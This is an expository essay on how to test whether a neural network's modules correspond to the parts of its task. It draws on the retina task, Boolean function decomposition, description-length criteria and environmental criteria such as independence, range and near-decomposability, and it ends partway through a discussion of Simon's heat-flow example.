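# Measuring whether a neural network's modules match the modules of its task

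## What would it mean for a network's modules to match its task?

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing elements that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Some of these elements may form modules, which are groups with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to everything else. Many tasks can also be divided into parts. To add two handwritten digits, for example, a system has to recognise each digit and then compute the sum. Researchers study whether a network's modules match the parts of its task, with each module performing one part. This matters to anyone who hopes to understand a large network by studying its parts one at a time.

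### Networks and how they come to work

Each element, or unit, multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes on some function of the total. Units usually stand in layers. An input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers transform them, and an output layer gives the answer. In the small networks that Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, studied, the output of unit *j* is

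$$y_j = \tanh\Big(\lambda\big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,y_i + b\big)\Big)$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the output of unit *i* in the layer before, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*, and *b* is a threshold. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Clune and colleagues set λ to 20, which makes the curve so steep that each unit behaves almost like a switch.

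Engineers usually find the weights by gradient descent. They give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and calculate for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. They then move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing *w* with *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η sets the step size. After many rounds the network performs the task, but nobody has chosen how it does so. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

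The other route is an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from a population of random networks, scores each one on the task, copies the better ones more often and makes random changes to the copies. Clune and colleagues ran populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Each new network had a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, along with small changes to its weights and thresholds. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) points out that the most common training method changes only the weights of existing connections. Evolution can also change which connections exist, and this difference matters for modularity.

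### The retina task

Since 2005, researchers have used a toy problem called the retina task to study how modular networks evolve. The input is an image of eight pixels, each on or off, with four in the left half and four in the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, 8 of which count as an "object", and the list of objects differs slightly between the two halves. The network must give a positive output if both halves contain an object, and a negative one otherwise. Only 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible images require a positive output, so a network that always gives a negative one is right for three quarters of the images.

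The task has two obvious subtasks, which are smaller problems whose answers help to solve the whole. One is to decide whether the left half holds an object, and the other is to decide the same for the right half. Neither needs information from the opposite side, and the final step needs only a yes or no from each.

However, a network doesn't have to work this way. Its score depends only on its final answers, which it could in principle reach by recognising whole eight-pixel images. Clune and colleagues searched for good retina networks at every combination of modularity and total connection length and found perfect ones throughout the range, so we can't infer a network's internal organisation from a perfect score.

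### Modules of wiring and modules of function

A structural module is a group of units with stronger connections to each other than to the rest of the network, so one can find it from the connections alone. A functional module is a part of the network that does one job and is little needed for others. Finding one requires observing the network as it runs or interfering with it, for instance by ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing which abilities suffer. Béna and Goodman (2025) make the same distinction in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, and add that functional modules may or may not be the same groups as the structural ones.

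The functional idea owes much to cognitive science. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine features of mental modules, including speed, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The central feature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Visual illusions are the standard example, since two lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them the same. Later writers loosened the definition, and in one extreme version any functionally specialised mechanism counts as a module. Research on neural networks mostly uses a definition close to this one.

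Fodor also cared whether modules exist because he thought that a science succeeds where nature has "joints", meaning fairly simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place. Researchers who try to explain trained networks hope to find such subsystems too. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, value modular systems because an analyst can inspect each module and then combine the findings into an account of the whole. A network's individual units and layers serve this purpose poorly. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single units respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and that whole layers are too coarse to be natural parts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for subsystems in large language models by comparing the neurons that the models use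 for 46 tasks with the division of labour in the human brain.

The interest in wiring came from evolutionary biology. Metabolic pathways, gene regulation and animal brains all form networks with dense clusters, and biologists disagree about why. One hypothesis is that clusters evolve in environments whose goals keep combining the same subgoals in new ways. Clune and colleagues tested another hypothesis, that clusters are a by-product of evolutionary pressure to limit connections.

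### What a claim of correspondence needs

To test whether a network's modules match its task, we have to divide the network into modules, divide the task into modules and choose a rule for comparing the two divisions. Changing any of these choices may change the result.

An analyst can divide the network by its wiring or by its function. Dividing the task requires a judgement about what its parts are, which is easy for the retina task and harder for other tasks. Ellefsen and colleagues also evolved controllers for a six-legged robot and had to decide how to group the outputs that drive its joints. They grouped them by direction of movement, but grouping them by leg would also have been reasonable. A network that matched one grouping would not have matched the other.

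For the comparison, Ellefsen and colleagues devised an explicit rule. In the retina task it looks at the eight input units and at the modules in which a clustering algorithm has placed them. Uniformity is the share of inputs that lie in the main module of their own half. The conflict score is 1 minus the share of left–right pairs of inputs that lie in the same module. The distance between the two divisions is then

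$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{uniformity} + \text{conflict score}}{2}$$

and a perfect match gives 0. Suppose that a network has two modules and that one left pixel has strayed into the right-hand one. Uniformity is 7/8, since seven of the eight inputs are in their proper place. The stray pixel conflicts with all four right-hand pixels, which makes 4 conflicts among 16 pairs and a conflict score of 3/4. The distance comes to about 0.19.

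The raw distance needs a baseline. If all eight inputs fall into a single module, uniformity is perfect and the conflict score is 0, so the distance is 0.5. If each input is its own module, there are no conflicts, uniformity is 1/4 and the distance is 0.375, even though the network has not grouped anything. Modules should count as matching the task only if they agree with it more than chance or a trivial division would. Even an exact match can be luck, since one of the 35 ways to split eight pixels into two groups of four separates left from right.

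The rule also has a blind spot. It compares groups of inputs, and so it cannot reveal what the hidden units do with them.

### Four imagined retina networks

Wiring and function can each follow the task or fail to, and small imaginary networks make the possibilities easier to keep apart.

In one possible network, some hidden units receive only left pixels and the others only right pixels. Each group determines whether its own half contains an object, and one output unit combines the two answers, so both the network's wiring and its function divide into left and right. A clustering algorithm would find the two groups, and interventions would confirm what each one does. Fixing the left group's answer at "object present" would turn the network into a perfect detector of objects on the right, and fixing the right group's answer the same way would do the same for objects on the left.

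Two groups of hidden units could instead each receive all eight pixels, with no connections between the groups. Each group then works out the complete answer, and the output unit adds the two results. The wiring among the hidden units is as modular as before, but each group handles both sides. Switching off one group does no harm, because the other is a duplicate. A less extreme form of this occurs in trained networks. Béna and Goodman built networks from two modules, gave each module its own image of a digit, and chose a task that the modules could solve by exchanging a single bit. Even when the wiring was close to the maximum modularity for two equal groups, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits.

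Function can also be divided in a network whose wiring is dense. Let *L* be 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 if not, and let *R* be the same for the right. Suppose that one layer contains two units with the activities

$$u_1 = L + R, \qquad u_2 = L - R.$$

Both units mix the left answer, *L*, with the right answer, *R*, so switching off either unit spoils both answers. The next layer can recover *L* as half the sum of *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and *R* as half their difference. All four connections between these layers have a weight of size ½, so a map of connection strengths shows no clusters. The two answers are instead separated by direction of activity. A change in *L* moves both units by the same amount in the same direction, while a change in *R* moves them by the same amount in opposite directions. Removing the shared movement erases *L* and leaves *R* intact.

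Such a set of directions is called a subspace. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found functional modules of this kind in trained networks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which damaging part A harms task 1 but spares task 2, and damaging part B does the reverse. In one network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, ablating selected units gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks, while ablating subspaces gave 0.47. These scores concern activity and provide little information about how dense the wiring was, but they show that searching only for groups of units can miss a real division of labour.

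In the last imaginary network, one cluster receives pixels 1, 2 and 7 and the other receives the remaining five. Neither cluster answers the left question or the right question, or solves the whole task. Each passes on partial evidence that later units combine, so although the network does have clusters, they don't correspond to the parts of the task.

A network can form clusters for reasons unrelated to the parts of its task. Filan and colleagues made networks more clusterable by randomly assigning hidden units to groups before training and strengthening the weights within each group, without considering the task's parts. Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections increased modularity even in a task they had designed to have no separate parts, where the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than in the retina task, so the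 task's structure had some influence, but the penalty was enough to produce clusters even when the task had no separate parts.

### Why a modularity score cannot settle the question

The usual measure of modular wiring is Q, the share of a network's connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. It is computed only from the connections and a grouping of the units. Filan and colleagues note the same limit in their own measure of clustering, which uses only the learned weights, not the data or the units' activity.

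Q therefore cannot distinguish one task division from another. Suppose a second network has the same pattern of connections as the first imaginary network, with its clean left and right clusters, but is built for a scrambled retina, on which pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6 form one object and pixels 3, 4, 7 and 8 form the other. The two networks have the same Q, even though each cluster in the second draws half its pixels from the left and half from the right. We have to check which pixels feed the clusters to learn which division they follow, and test the clusters' function to learn whether they do the corresponding jobs.

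When Ellefsen and colleagues selected retina networks for high Q as well as for performance, 22% of the winning networks grouped their inputs by left and right. When they selected for that particular grouping instead, 92% did. Random splits into two equal groups would produce the left-right grouping only 1 time in 35, so selecting for modular wiring did favour the natural division, but most of the networks selected this way still grouped their inputs differently.

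## How can a single task be divided into modules?

A task is a function that assigns an output to every possible input. The retina task has eight pixels that are each on or off, so its function is a list of 256 answers, and nothing in the list marks out subtasks. The task seems to have obvious parts because people usually describe it as detecting an object on the left, detecting an object on the right, and combining the two answers, but someone could describe it differently and name other parts. To find subtasks in the function itself, we have to check whether a few simpler functions, each with fewer inputs, can together produce the same 256 answers.

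### Drawing a task as a graph

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) represents a way of splitting a function as a function graph. Input nodes hold the input bits, and arrows lead from them to gate nodes, each of which computes AND or OR or passes its input on unchanged. An arrow may flip the bit it carries. The arrows never form a loop, and the final nodes hold the outputs. A sub-function is a subset of nodes that do one job together, with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Structural modules in a network fit the same description, so a network can be compared with its task by comparing two graphs.

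Sub-functions are input-separable if their incoming arrows come from non-overlapping sets of nodes. A sub-function is reused if it has two or more outgoing arrows. In a natural function graph of the retina task, one group of gates handles the left half, another handles the right half, and an AND gate combines their results. The two groups are input-separable, but neither is reused, since each feeds only the final gate. Both would be reused if the task had a second output that was positive whenever at least one half held an object. Reuse means using the same result more than once, not repeating an operation on different inputs. For example, computing the AND of pixels 1 and 2 and the AND of pixels 5 and 6 involves no reuse, and a network would have to learn the two gates separately.

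Recent work uses similar graphs for functions of real numbers. In the version that Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, adopt, each node *v* has its own local function *g<sub>v</sub>* and computes

$$z_v = g_v\big((z_u)_{u \in \mathrm{pa}(v)}\big)$$

where pa(*v*) is the set of nodes with arrows into *v*. The value at the output node is the value of the whole function. The function is *k*-compositionally sparse if some graph computes it in which no node takes more than *k* inputs and the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the number of input variables. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related definition and allows the local functions to differ greatly in their number of inputs and their complexity from one level to the next, so parts need not have any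 standard size.

Almost every task of practical interest has a sparse graph, so having one doesn't show that a task has real parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proved that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025) explains why in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. Each step of a computation depends on only a few symbols in memory, so laying out the steps in order gives a circuit whose gates have at most three inputs each. Even an encryption function, which is designed to scramble its input, has such a graph. We therefore need a way to measure how well a particular division suits a task.

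### Counting columns

Circuit designers have had such a measure since the late 1950s and early 1960s, as part of a method called Ashenhurst–Curtis decomposition. They split a function's inputs into two sets, *A* and *B*, and draw a table with one column for every possible input pattern for *A* and one row for every possible input pattern for *B*. They fill each cell with the function's output for that pair of patterns, then count the number of different columns.

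If two patterns of *A* have identical columns, the answer is the same for both whatever *B* shows, so whatever computes the final answer doesn't need to know which of the two occurred. If their columns differ in even one row, it does. The number of distinct columns, μ, is therefore the number of different messages that the *A* side must be able to pass on. Tempia Calvino, Mishchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Boolean Decomposition for Delay-driven LUT Mapping*, put this as follows. The function has the form

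$$f(x_A, x_B) = F\big(h(x_A),\, x_B\big)$$

where *h* produces *M* bits, exactly when

$$M \ge \lceil \log_2 \mu \rceil .$$

In one example, *A* has four inputs and *B* has two. The table has 16 columns, but only 4 are distinct, so two bits can replace the four inputs of *A*.

To apply the method to the retina, we let *A* be the four left pixels and *B* the four right ones, which gives 16 columns and 16 rows. When the left half holds no object, the answer is negative in every row. When it holds one, the answer is positive in exactly the rows where the right half also holds an object. The table has only these two kinds of column, so one bit is enough to tell them apart.

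Now suppose that the task is to report whether at least four of the eight pixels are on. If no left pixels are on, all four right pixels must be on. If one left pixel is on, at least three right pixels must be on, and so on until all four left pixels are on and the right half doesn't matter. There are 5 distinct columns, one for each possible number of left pixels that are on, and log<sub>2</sub> 5 is about 2.3 bits. A single image needs three binary connections because the number of connections must be whole, but seven bits are enough to encode the left-hand counts of three images together.

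The third task is parity, in which the answer is positive if an odd number of pixels are on. The left half affects the answer only through its parity, so there are 2 distinct columns and one bit is enough.

These counts show that separability is a matter of degree. The lowest count, a single column, means that the answer does not depend on the left half, so nothing has to pass between the sides. This is true of each output when a network must name two digits shown side by side and has a separate set of outputs for each digit. The highest count, 16 distinct columns, means that the left half must pass on all four bits. A function with 256 randomly chosen answers would almost always have 16. The four-pixel task, which Clune and colleagues used as their example of a task without separate parts, falls between these extremes. It has no one-bit division into halves, but two groups of units could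 still each count the pixels on their own side and pass on the totals. The task is less separable than the retina task but not inseparable, so some left–right clustering in networks that perform it would not be surprising.

The count for one split doesn't show whether the task favours that split over others. To check, we need an exact definition of an object. Suppose a half holds an object when an odd number of its four pixels are on. Then 8 of its 16 patterns are objects, the same number as in the original task. The table compares the left–right split with the other 34 ways to split the pixels into two sets of four.

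| Task | Distinct columns, left against right | Bits the left half must pass on | Distinct columns, any other even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on both sides | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| At least four pixels on | 5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Parity of all pixels | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the retina task, any split that mixes the halves doubles the number of messages, because each set then has to send messages about its share of both objects. Left against right is therefore the single best even split. In the parity task, every split needs the same low number of messages as left against right does in the retina task. A network that divided the parity task into left and right would have found a workable division, but one no better than any other.

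The count can also depend on which half sends the message. Suppose that two of the right-hand pixels encode a number from 1 to 4, and the task is to report the value of the left-hand pixel with that number. The right half needs to send only the number, which takes two bits. If the left half sends the message instead, it must include all four of its pixels, since any of them might be the one to report.

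Subtasks may also share some inputs. The general form of the method allows for this with a third set of variables, which both the first and final stages can use. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026) applies this form to secure computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their private data to one another. Joint steps use a lot of resources, so the aim is to find a decomposition that lets each party do as much as possible alone.

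The table soon becomes impractical for larger tasks, because each additional input in *A* doubles the number of columns. Bioch (2002), in *Modular Decomposition of Boolean Functions*, gives a fast test of whether one bit can summarise a given set of inputs, but it works only for monotone functions, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. He proved that the question is coNP-complete for Boolean functions in general, so no method is likely to answer it quickly in every case.

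Learning makes this harder because the learner sees only a few of the cells. Perkowski and Grygiel (1995), in *A Survey of Literature on Function Decomposition*, expected a learning problem with 100 binary inputs to have at most 10,000 known answers, out of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Two incomplete columns can count as one if they agree wherever both are filled in, so the number of columns depends on how one fills the blanks. Some cells stay blank permanently because certain inputs never occur together in the learner's environment.

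### One function, several decompositions

Even a complete table may leave the parts of a task undetermined. Take the function

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } x_3 \text{ and } (x_4 \text{ or } x_5).$$

Bioch calls a set of inputs modular if a single bit can summarise it. In his example, inputs 1, 2 and 3 form one modular set and inputs 3, 4 and 5 form another, so input 3 can belong to either part. Under a theorem he presents, usually credited to Ashenhurst, if two modular sets partly overlap, the overlap and the two leftover pieces are also modular, and the function combines the three pieces by a single operation, which is AND, OR or parity. Each of these operations gives the same result however the pieces are bracketed, just as (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). In one-bit decompositions, the only choice in how to group the inputs comes from this rebracketing.

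A single tree can therefore record all the one-bit decompositions of a function, with at most 2*n* − 1 nodes for *n* inputs, or 15 for eight pixels. In the retina task with odd-numbered objects, 31 of the 255 non-empty sets of pixels are modular: every set that stays within one half, and the set of all eight. In the parity task, all 255 are modular. When the task is to detect whether at least four pixels are on, only the single pixels and the full set are modular, so the function has no nontrivial one-bit parts. Many tasks thus have a fairly definite one-bit structure, and parity is an extreme case. Bioch shows that every set of inputs is modular exactly when the function combines all its inputs, some possibly negated, by AND alone, OR alone or parity alone.

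The ambiguity grows when we want a full function graph. If each step combines two values, 135,135 different trees compute the parity of eight pixels. Poggio illustrates hierarchical structure with a product of eight numbers, multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. The same number of trees compute this product. His formula pairs the first number with the second, but pairing the first with the fifth would give the same result.

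Graphs can also differ in what their gates compute. The parity of two bits is positive when exactly one of them is on. One graph can test whether only the first bit is on and whether only the second is on, then combine the results with OR. Another can test whether at least one bit is on and whether both are, then give a positive output if the first test passes and the second fails. The two graphs share no intermediate values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 56 formulas for this function that use AND, OR and negation and are at most three levels deep.

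The number of levels in a circuit also affects whether it contains separate sub-functions. With AND gates, OR gates and flipped bits, a tree for the parity of eight pixels takes 21 gates in six levels, and it can contain one input-separable sub-function for each half of the pixels. The standard two-level solution has 128 AND gates, one for each pattern with an odd number of pixels on, and a single OR gate that combines their outputs. Every AND gate takes all eight pixels as input, so this circuit computes the same function without the separate sub-functions.

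Patil and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which two graphs represent the same function. In the graph with five levels, two input-separable sub-functions feed an intermediate one, which two output sub-functions reuse. The graph with fewer levels keeps the two input-separable sub-functions but merges everything after them into one block. The networks they trained and pruned tended to show whichever structure their depth allowed.

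If a task has many valid decompositions, a claim that a network matches "the" modules of its task is incomplete. One could look for a rule that picks out a single decomposition, let the learner's design limit the choice, or accept that there are several.

### Choosing the shortest description

A natural rule is to prefer the decomposition that takes the least space to write down. Perkowski and Grygiel describe an early version called decomposed function cardinality, which adds up the sizes of the tables that define the parts. The table for a part with *k* inputs and *n* outputs has size *n* × 2<sup>*k*</sup>. The undivided retina task has a table of size 256. Dividing it into left and right gives a total of 36, with 16 for each half and 4 for the final AND. With odd-numbered objects, a single split that mixes the halves gives a total of 80, because each set of pixels has to produce two bits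 and the final part has four inputs. The rule therefore favours the left–right division, which is also the intuitive choice.

The rule also has a practical justification. Perkowski and Grygiel wrote for a US Air Force group that used decomposition as a form of machine learning, and they assumed that the decomposition with the shortest description would best predict answers missing from the data. If they are right, the shortest description captures regularities in the task, so preferring it is more than a matter of taste.

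However, the rule can end in a tie. All 135,135 trees for parity consist of seven two-input parts and have a decomposed function cardinality of 28. The result also depends on what we count. Decomposed function cardinality assigns 4 to any two-input part with one output, so the AND of eight pixels gets the same score as their parity. If we count AND and OR gates instead, parity needs 21 and AND needs only 7. If we count levels, the two-level graph of parity ranks ahead of the tree, even though the graph has 129 gates and the tree has 21.

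A more general approach measures length in a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) uses this quantity to define compositional structure. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) applies it to internal representations, where the shortest program has to specify a vocabulary of parts, the "sentences" that describe each representation with those parts, and a rule for turning sentences back into representations. Minimizing the program's total length determines all three together, so nobody has to name the parts in advance. This would be a great advantage if the method carried over to tasks.

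*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the length of a description depends crucially on the method of description. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very large objects but can easily exceed the difference between two decompositions of a task with 256 answers. No algorithm can compute *K* exactly in general, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as a count of gates or table entries.

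Description length is also a weak basis for choosing between two divisions whose descriptions are nearly equal in length. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node than its rival. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Short descriptions are still useful for excluding wasteful divisions of a task, such as the mixed split of the retina.

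### Choosing what the learner can express

Another approach is to consider only the decompositions that a given network could implement. A network with one hidden layer cannot implement a six-level graph, so lacking the parts of that graph should not count against it. On this view, a task has modules only relative to a limit on depth, the number of units or the kinds of operation available. The finding about depth by Patil and colleagues would then be expected.

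The approach also gives decompositions a practical meaning, since a good one should make the task easier to learn. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of functions with known graphs, which they hid from the networks during training. Most of the functions had eight inputs and combined two values at a time, and the training sets ranged from 512 to 32,768 examples. Reference networks whose connections followed the hidden graph from the start needed substantially fewer examples than fully connected networks of the same size.

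Zhou and colleagues also designed a network that learns its own wiring by giving each unit a position in space and connecting only nearby units. Its advantage over fully connected networks depended on the task. Its learning-curve area, a measure of error across all training-set sizes, was 56% lower than theirs on tasks made of independent modules and 20% lower on a tree with four levels. The fully connected networks did better when the task was a single function of many inputs. Knowing how to divide a task therefore helps a learner when the task divides well, but a preference for local wiring can be a handicap when it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues treat the hidden graph as a reference and not as the one right answer, because other graphs can represent the same function and examples of inputs and outputs may not reveal which graph generated them.

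A network's architecture narrows the choice without settling it. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question how networks choose among the decompositions of a function, and whether anyone can predict or control the choice. *Learning the identity* (2026) explains why the freedom is so large. Suppose that the early layers of a network compute *g*<sub>1</sub> and the later layers compute *g*<sub>2</sub>. For any invertible function *h*,

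$$g_2 \circ g_1 = (g_2 \circ h^{-1}) \circ (h \circ g_1),$$

so the early layers can recode their result in any reversible way as long as the later layers undo it. The imaginary retina network that stored *L* + *R* and *L* − *R* in place of *L* and *R* is an instance. Which version a network learns depends on its starting weights and its training. In the experiments of *Learning the identity*, even networks that only had to reproduce their input did so by composing two functions that need not each be close to the identity.

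Networks trained on one task can also differ in how many units carry the same information. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to report the running parity, meaning whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were right every time. They then replaced the activity of a set of hidden units with the activity that another sequence had produced, and checked whether the output followed the parity of that other sequence. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Knowing that a network performs perfectly is therefore not enough to locate a subtask within it. The result doesn't show that the networks solved different subtasks, since the sets all carried the running parity.

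If we chose among the remaining decompositions by training the network first and reading the task's modules off what it learned, the network would match its task by definition and the comparison would be worthless. The learner's design can reasonably limit the candidate decompositions, but only if we state the limit before we look inside the trained network.

### Accepting a set of decompositions

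We could also keep every decomposition that meets a stated standard and check whether the network matches any of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar approach to explaining networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the parity of two bits, and found 85 sub-networks that each performed the whole task perfectly. On average, each sub-network had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. One pragmatic response they discuss is to accept an explanation if it lets us predict and control the network, even if others would do so equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

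Accepting a set of divisions suits predicting what a network will do, but it is less suited to testing whether the network shares its task's structure, because a larger set is easier to match by chance. A random even split finds the best division of the retina task only 1 time in 35, but it always finds a best division of parity, so a match on parity is no evidence of shared structure. The right baseline is the chance that a random split matches at least one accepted division. With that correction, accepting a set is the most defensible choice, because it reports the task's ambiguity instead of hiding it with a tie-breaking rule.

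The set also shrinks when a task requires more outputs. Suppose a network must output both the parity of all eight pixels and the parity of the left half. The left–right split still has 2 distinct columns, but each of the other 34 even splits now has 4, so one division stands out where none did before. Méloux and colleagues found a related effect in trained networks, where the number of valid interpretations fell as a network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to four. Functions that share intermediate results can identify some of the parts that a single function may leave undetermined.

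## When do factors of the environment count as separate modules?

The modules of a task depend on what the learner encounters as well as on the function it has to compute. For example, if a network has to name two digits side by side, with separate outputs for each, the function divides perfectly into two parts, one per digit. But if every image shows the same digit twice, only 10 of the 100 possible pairs occur, and a network that reads just the left digit and copies its name to both sets of outputs is always right. The function hasn't changed, but the network no longer needs a second digit reader.

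The two digits are environmental factors, which are variables in the world that can in principle change separately. There are at least four ways to decide whether such factors count as separate modules, and they don't always give the same result.

### Statistical independence

Two factors are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Mutual information measures how far they depart from this:

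$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a variable. Take two factors that are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and that agree with probability *q*. Each needs one bit on its own. To record both, we can spend one bit on *A* and then record only whether *B* agrees with it, which takes less than a bit when agreement is common. The mutual information is

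$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is 0 bits at *q* = 0.5, where the factors are independent, 0.53 bits at *q* = 0.9, and 1 bit at *q* = 1, where they are copies of each other. Exact independence is rare outside designed experiments, so anyone who uses this criterion has to decide how much shared information to allow. The choice matters, since Béna and Goodman found that their modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

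Independence also doesn't determine which variables are the factors. Let *L* and *R* be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let *D* be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these variables are independent and describe the world completely, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one pair. We can't keep all three as separate factors, because any two determine the third. Recording the three separately takes 3 bits and recording them together takes 2, so they share one bit of information that comparing them in pairs would not reveal.

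### Range

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the amount of information two factors share is a poor guide to whether a network will separate them. Whether the factors can take their extreme values together matters more in the networks the paper studies.

Their theory concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes a list of factors *s* in the activity *z* of its hidden units and then reconstructs the factors from that activity:

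$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

The activities cannot be negative, like the firing rates of brain cells. The best code is the one that reconstructs the factors perfectly with the smallest sum of average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. Dorrell and colleagues call a code modular if each unit depends on at most one factor.

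The sketch below shows two small worlds in which each factor can be −1, 0 or 1. Filled dots mark the eight combinations that occur in each world, all equally likely.

```
            corner missing         centre missing

 s2 =  1      ●   ●   ●              ●   ●   ●
       0      ●   ●   ●              ●   ·   ●
      -1      ·   ●   ●              ●   ●   ●

      s1 =   -1   0   1             -1   0   1
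```

The factors have the same mutual information in both worlds, 0.12 bits, but the best codes differ. A unit that responds to *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> needs a constant added to its activity to keep it from going negative. If the lower left corner is missing, the sum never falls below −1, so a constant of 1 is enough, and the unit's average squared activity is 2.5. Two pure units, one for each factor and with weights of the same size, have a combined average of at least 2.75, so mixing the factors takes less activity. If the centre is missing instead, the sum can fall to −2 and the constant has to be 2. The average squared activity is then 5.5 for the mixed unit and only 3.5 for the pure pair.

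The general result covers any finite set of examples. For two factors, measure each from its average and choose its sign so that it reaches no further below zero than above. The best code is modular exactly when

$$\Big(\min\,(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)\Big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\langle s_1 s_2\rangle > (w_1 \min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

for every pair of non-zero weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. The minimum on the left runs over the combinations that actually occur, and the angle brackets stand for an average. The difference between the two sides is the difference in activity cost between a mixed unit and two pure ones. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear. If every extreme corner occurs, the condition always holds.

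The best code can separate two factors with high mutual information and mix two with less, because it depends on which combinations of values occur. For example, two balanced binary factors that agree 90% of the time share 0.53 bits, but the best code separates them because all four combinations occur. If one combination never occurs and the other three are equally likely, the factors share only 0.25 bits, yet the best code mixes them.

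Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition in linear networks, where deleting a single critical data point turned a modular code into a mixed one. They also tested nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, the network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions held the pixel and where in that region it lay. When the two answers were independent, the hidden units separated them. Removing corner combinations of the two answers from the data caused increasing mixing, but removing the whole diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping every corner caused less mixing than removing corners, even when the mutual information was the same.

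Another experiment used recurrent networks that tracked their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. Increasing the share of rooms with fixed reward places increased the correlation between position and reward, but separate units represented the two until every room had fixed reward places and some combinations became impossible.

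The criterion applies less widely than its name suggests. It depends on requiring nonnegative activity and on a penalty for energy use. Without these constraints, the networks in the lit-pixel task did not separate their two answers even when the answers were independent. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, so a one-in-a-million combination of factor values affects the result as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues showed that a network allowed to give up some accuracy to save energy ignores very rare combinations. Finally, the theorem applies only to single units. A network could still keep two factors in separate subspaces even if every unit mixes them.

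An incomplete list of factors can also mislead an analyst. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each unit encoded one object. An analyst who knew of only two objects would have found units that seemed to respond to both but actually encoded the third.

### Weak interaction over time

Independence and range both treat the environment as a collection of snapshots. Another approach is to look at how its parts affect each other over time. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described many natural and social systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are much stronger within their parts than between them. According to *Complex systems* (2011), each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only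 in an aggregate way.

Simon's example is heat in an insulated building, where thick walls divide the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose that there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Let heat pass between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between any two cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 0.01. A temperature difference inside a room then halves every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms' averages takes about 17 hours to halve. The average temperature of room *A* follows

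$$\frac{d\bar T_A}{dt} = 0.02\,(\bar T_B - \bar T_A),$$

so room *B* affects it only through its own average, and how the heat is spread among *B*'s cubicles makes no difference.

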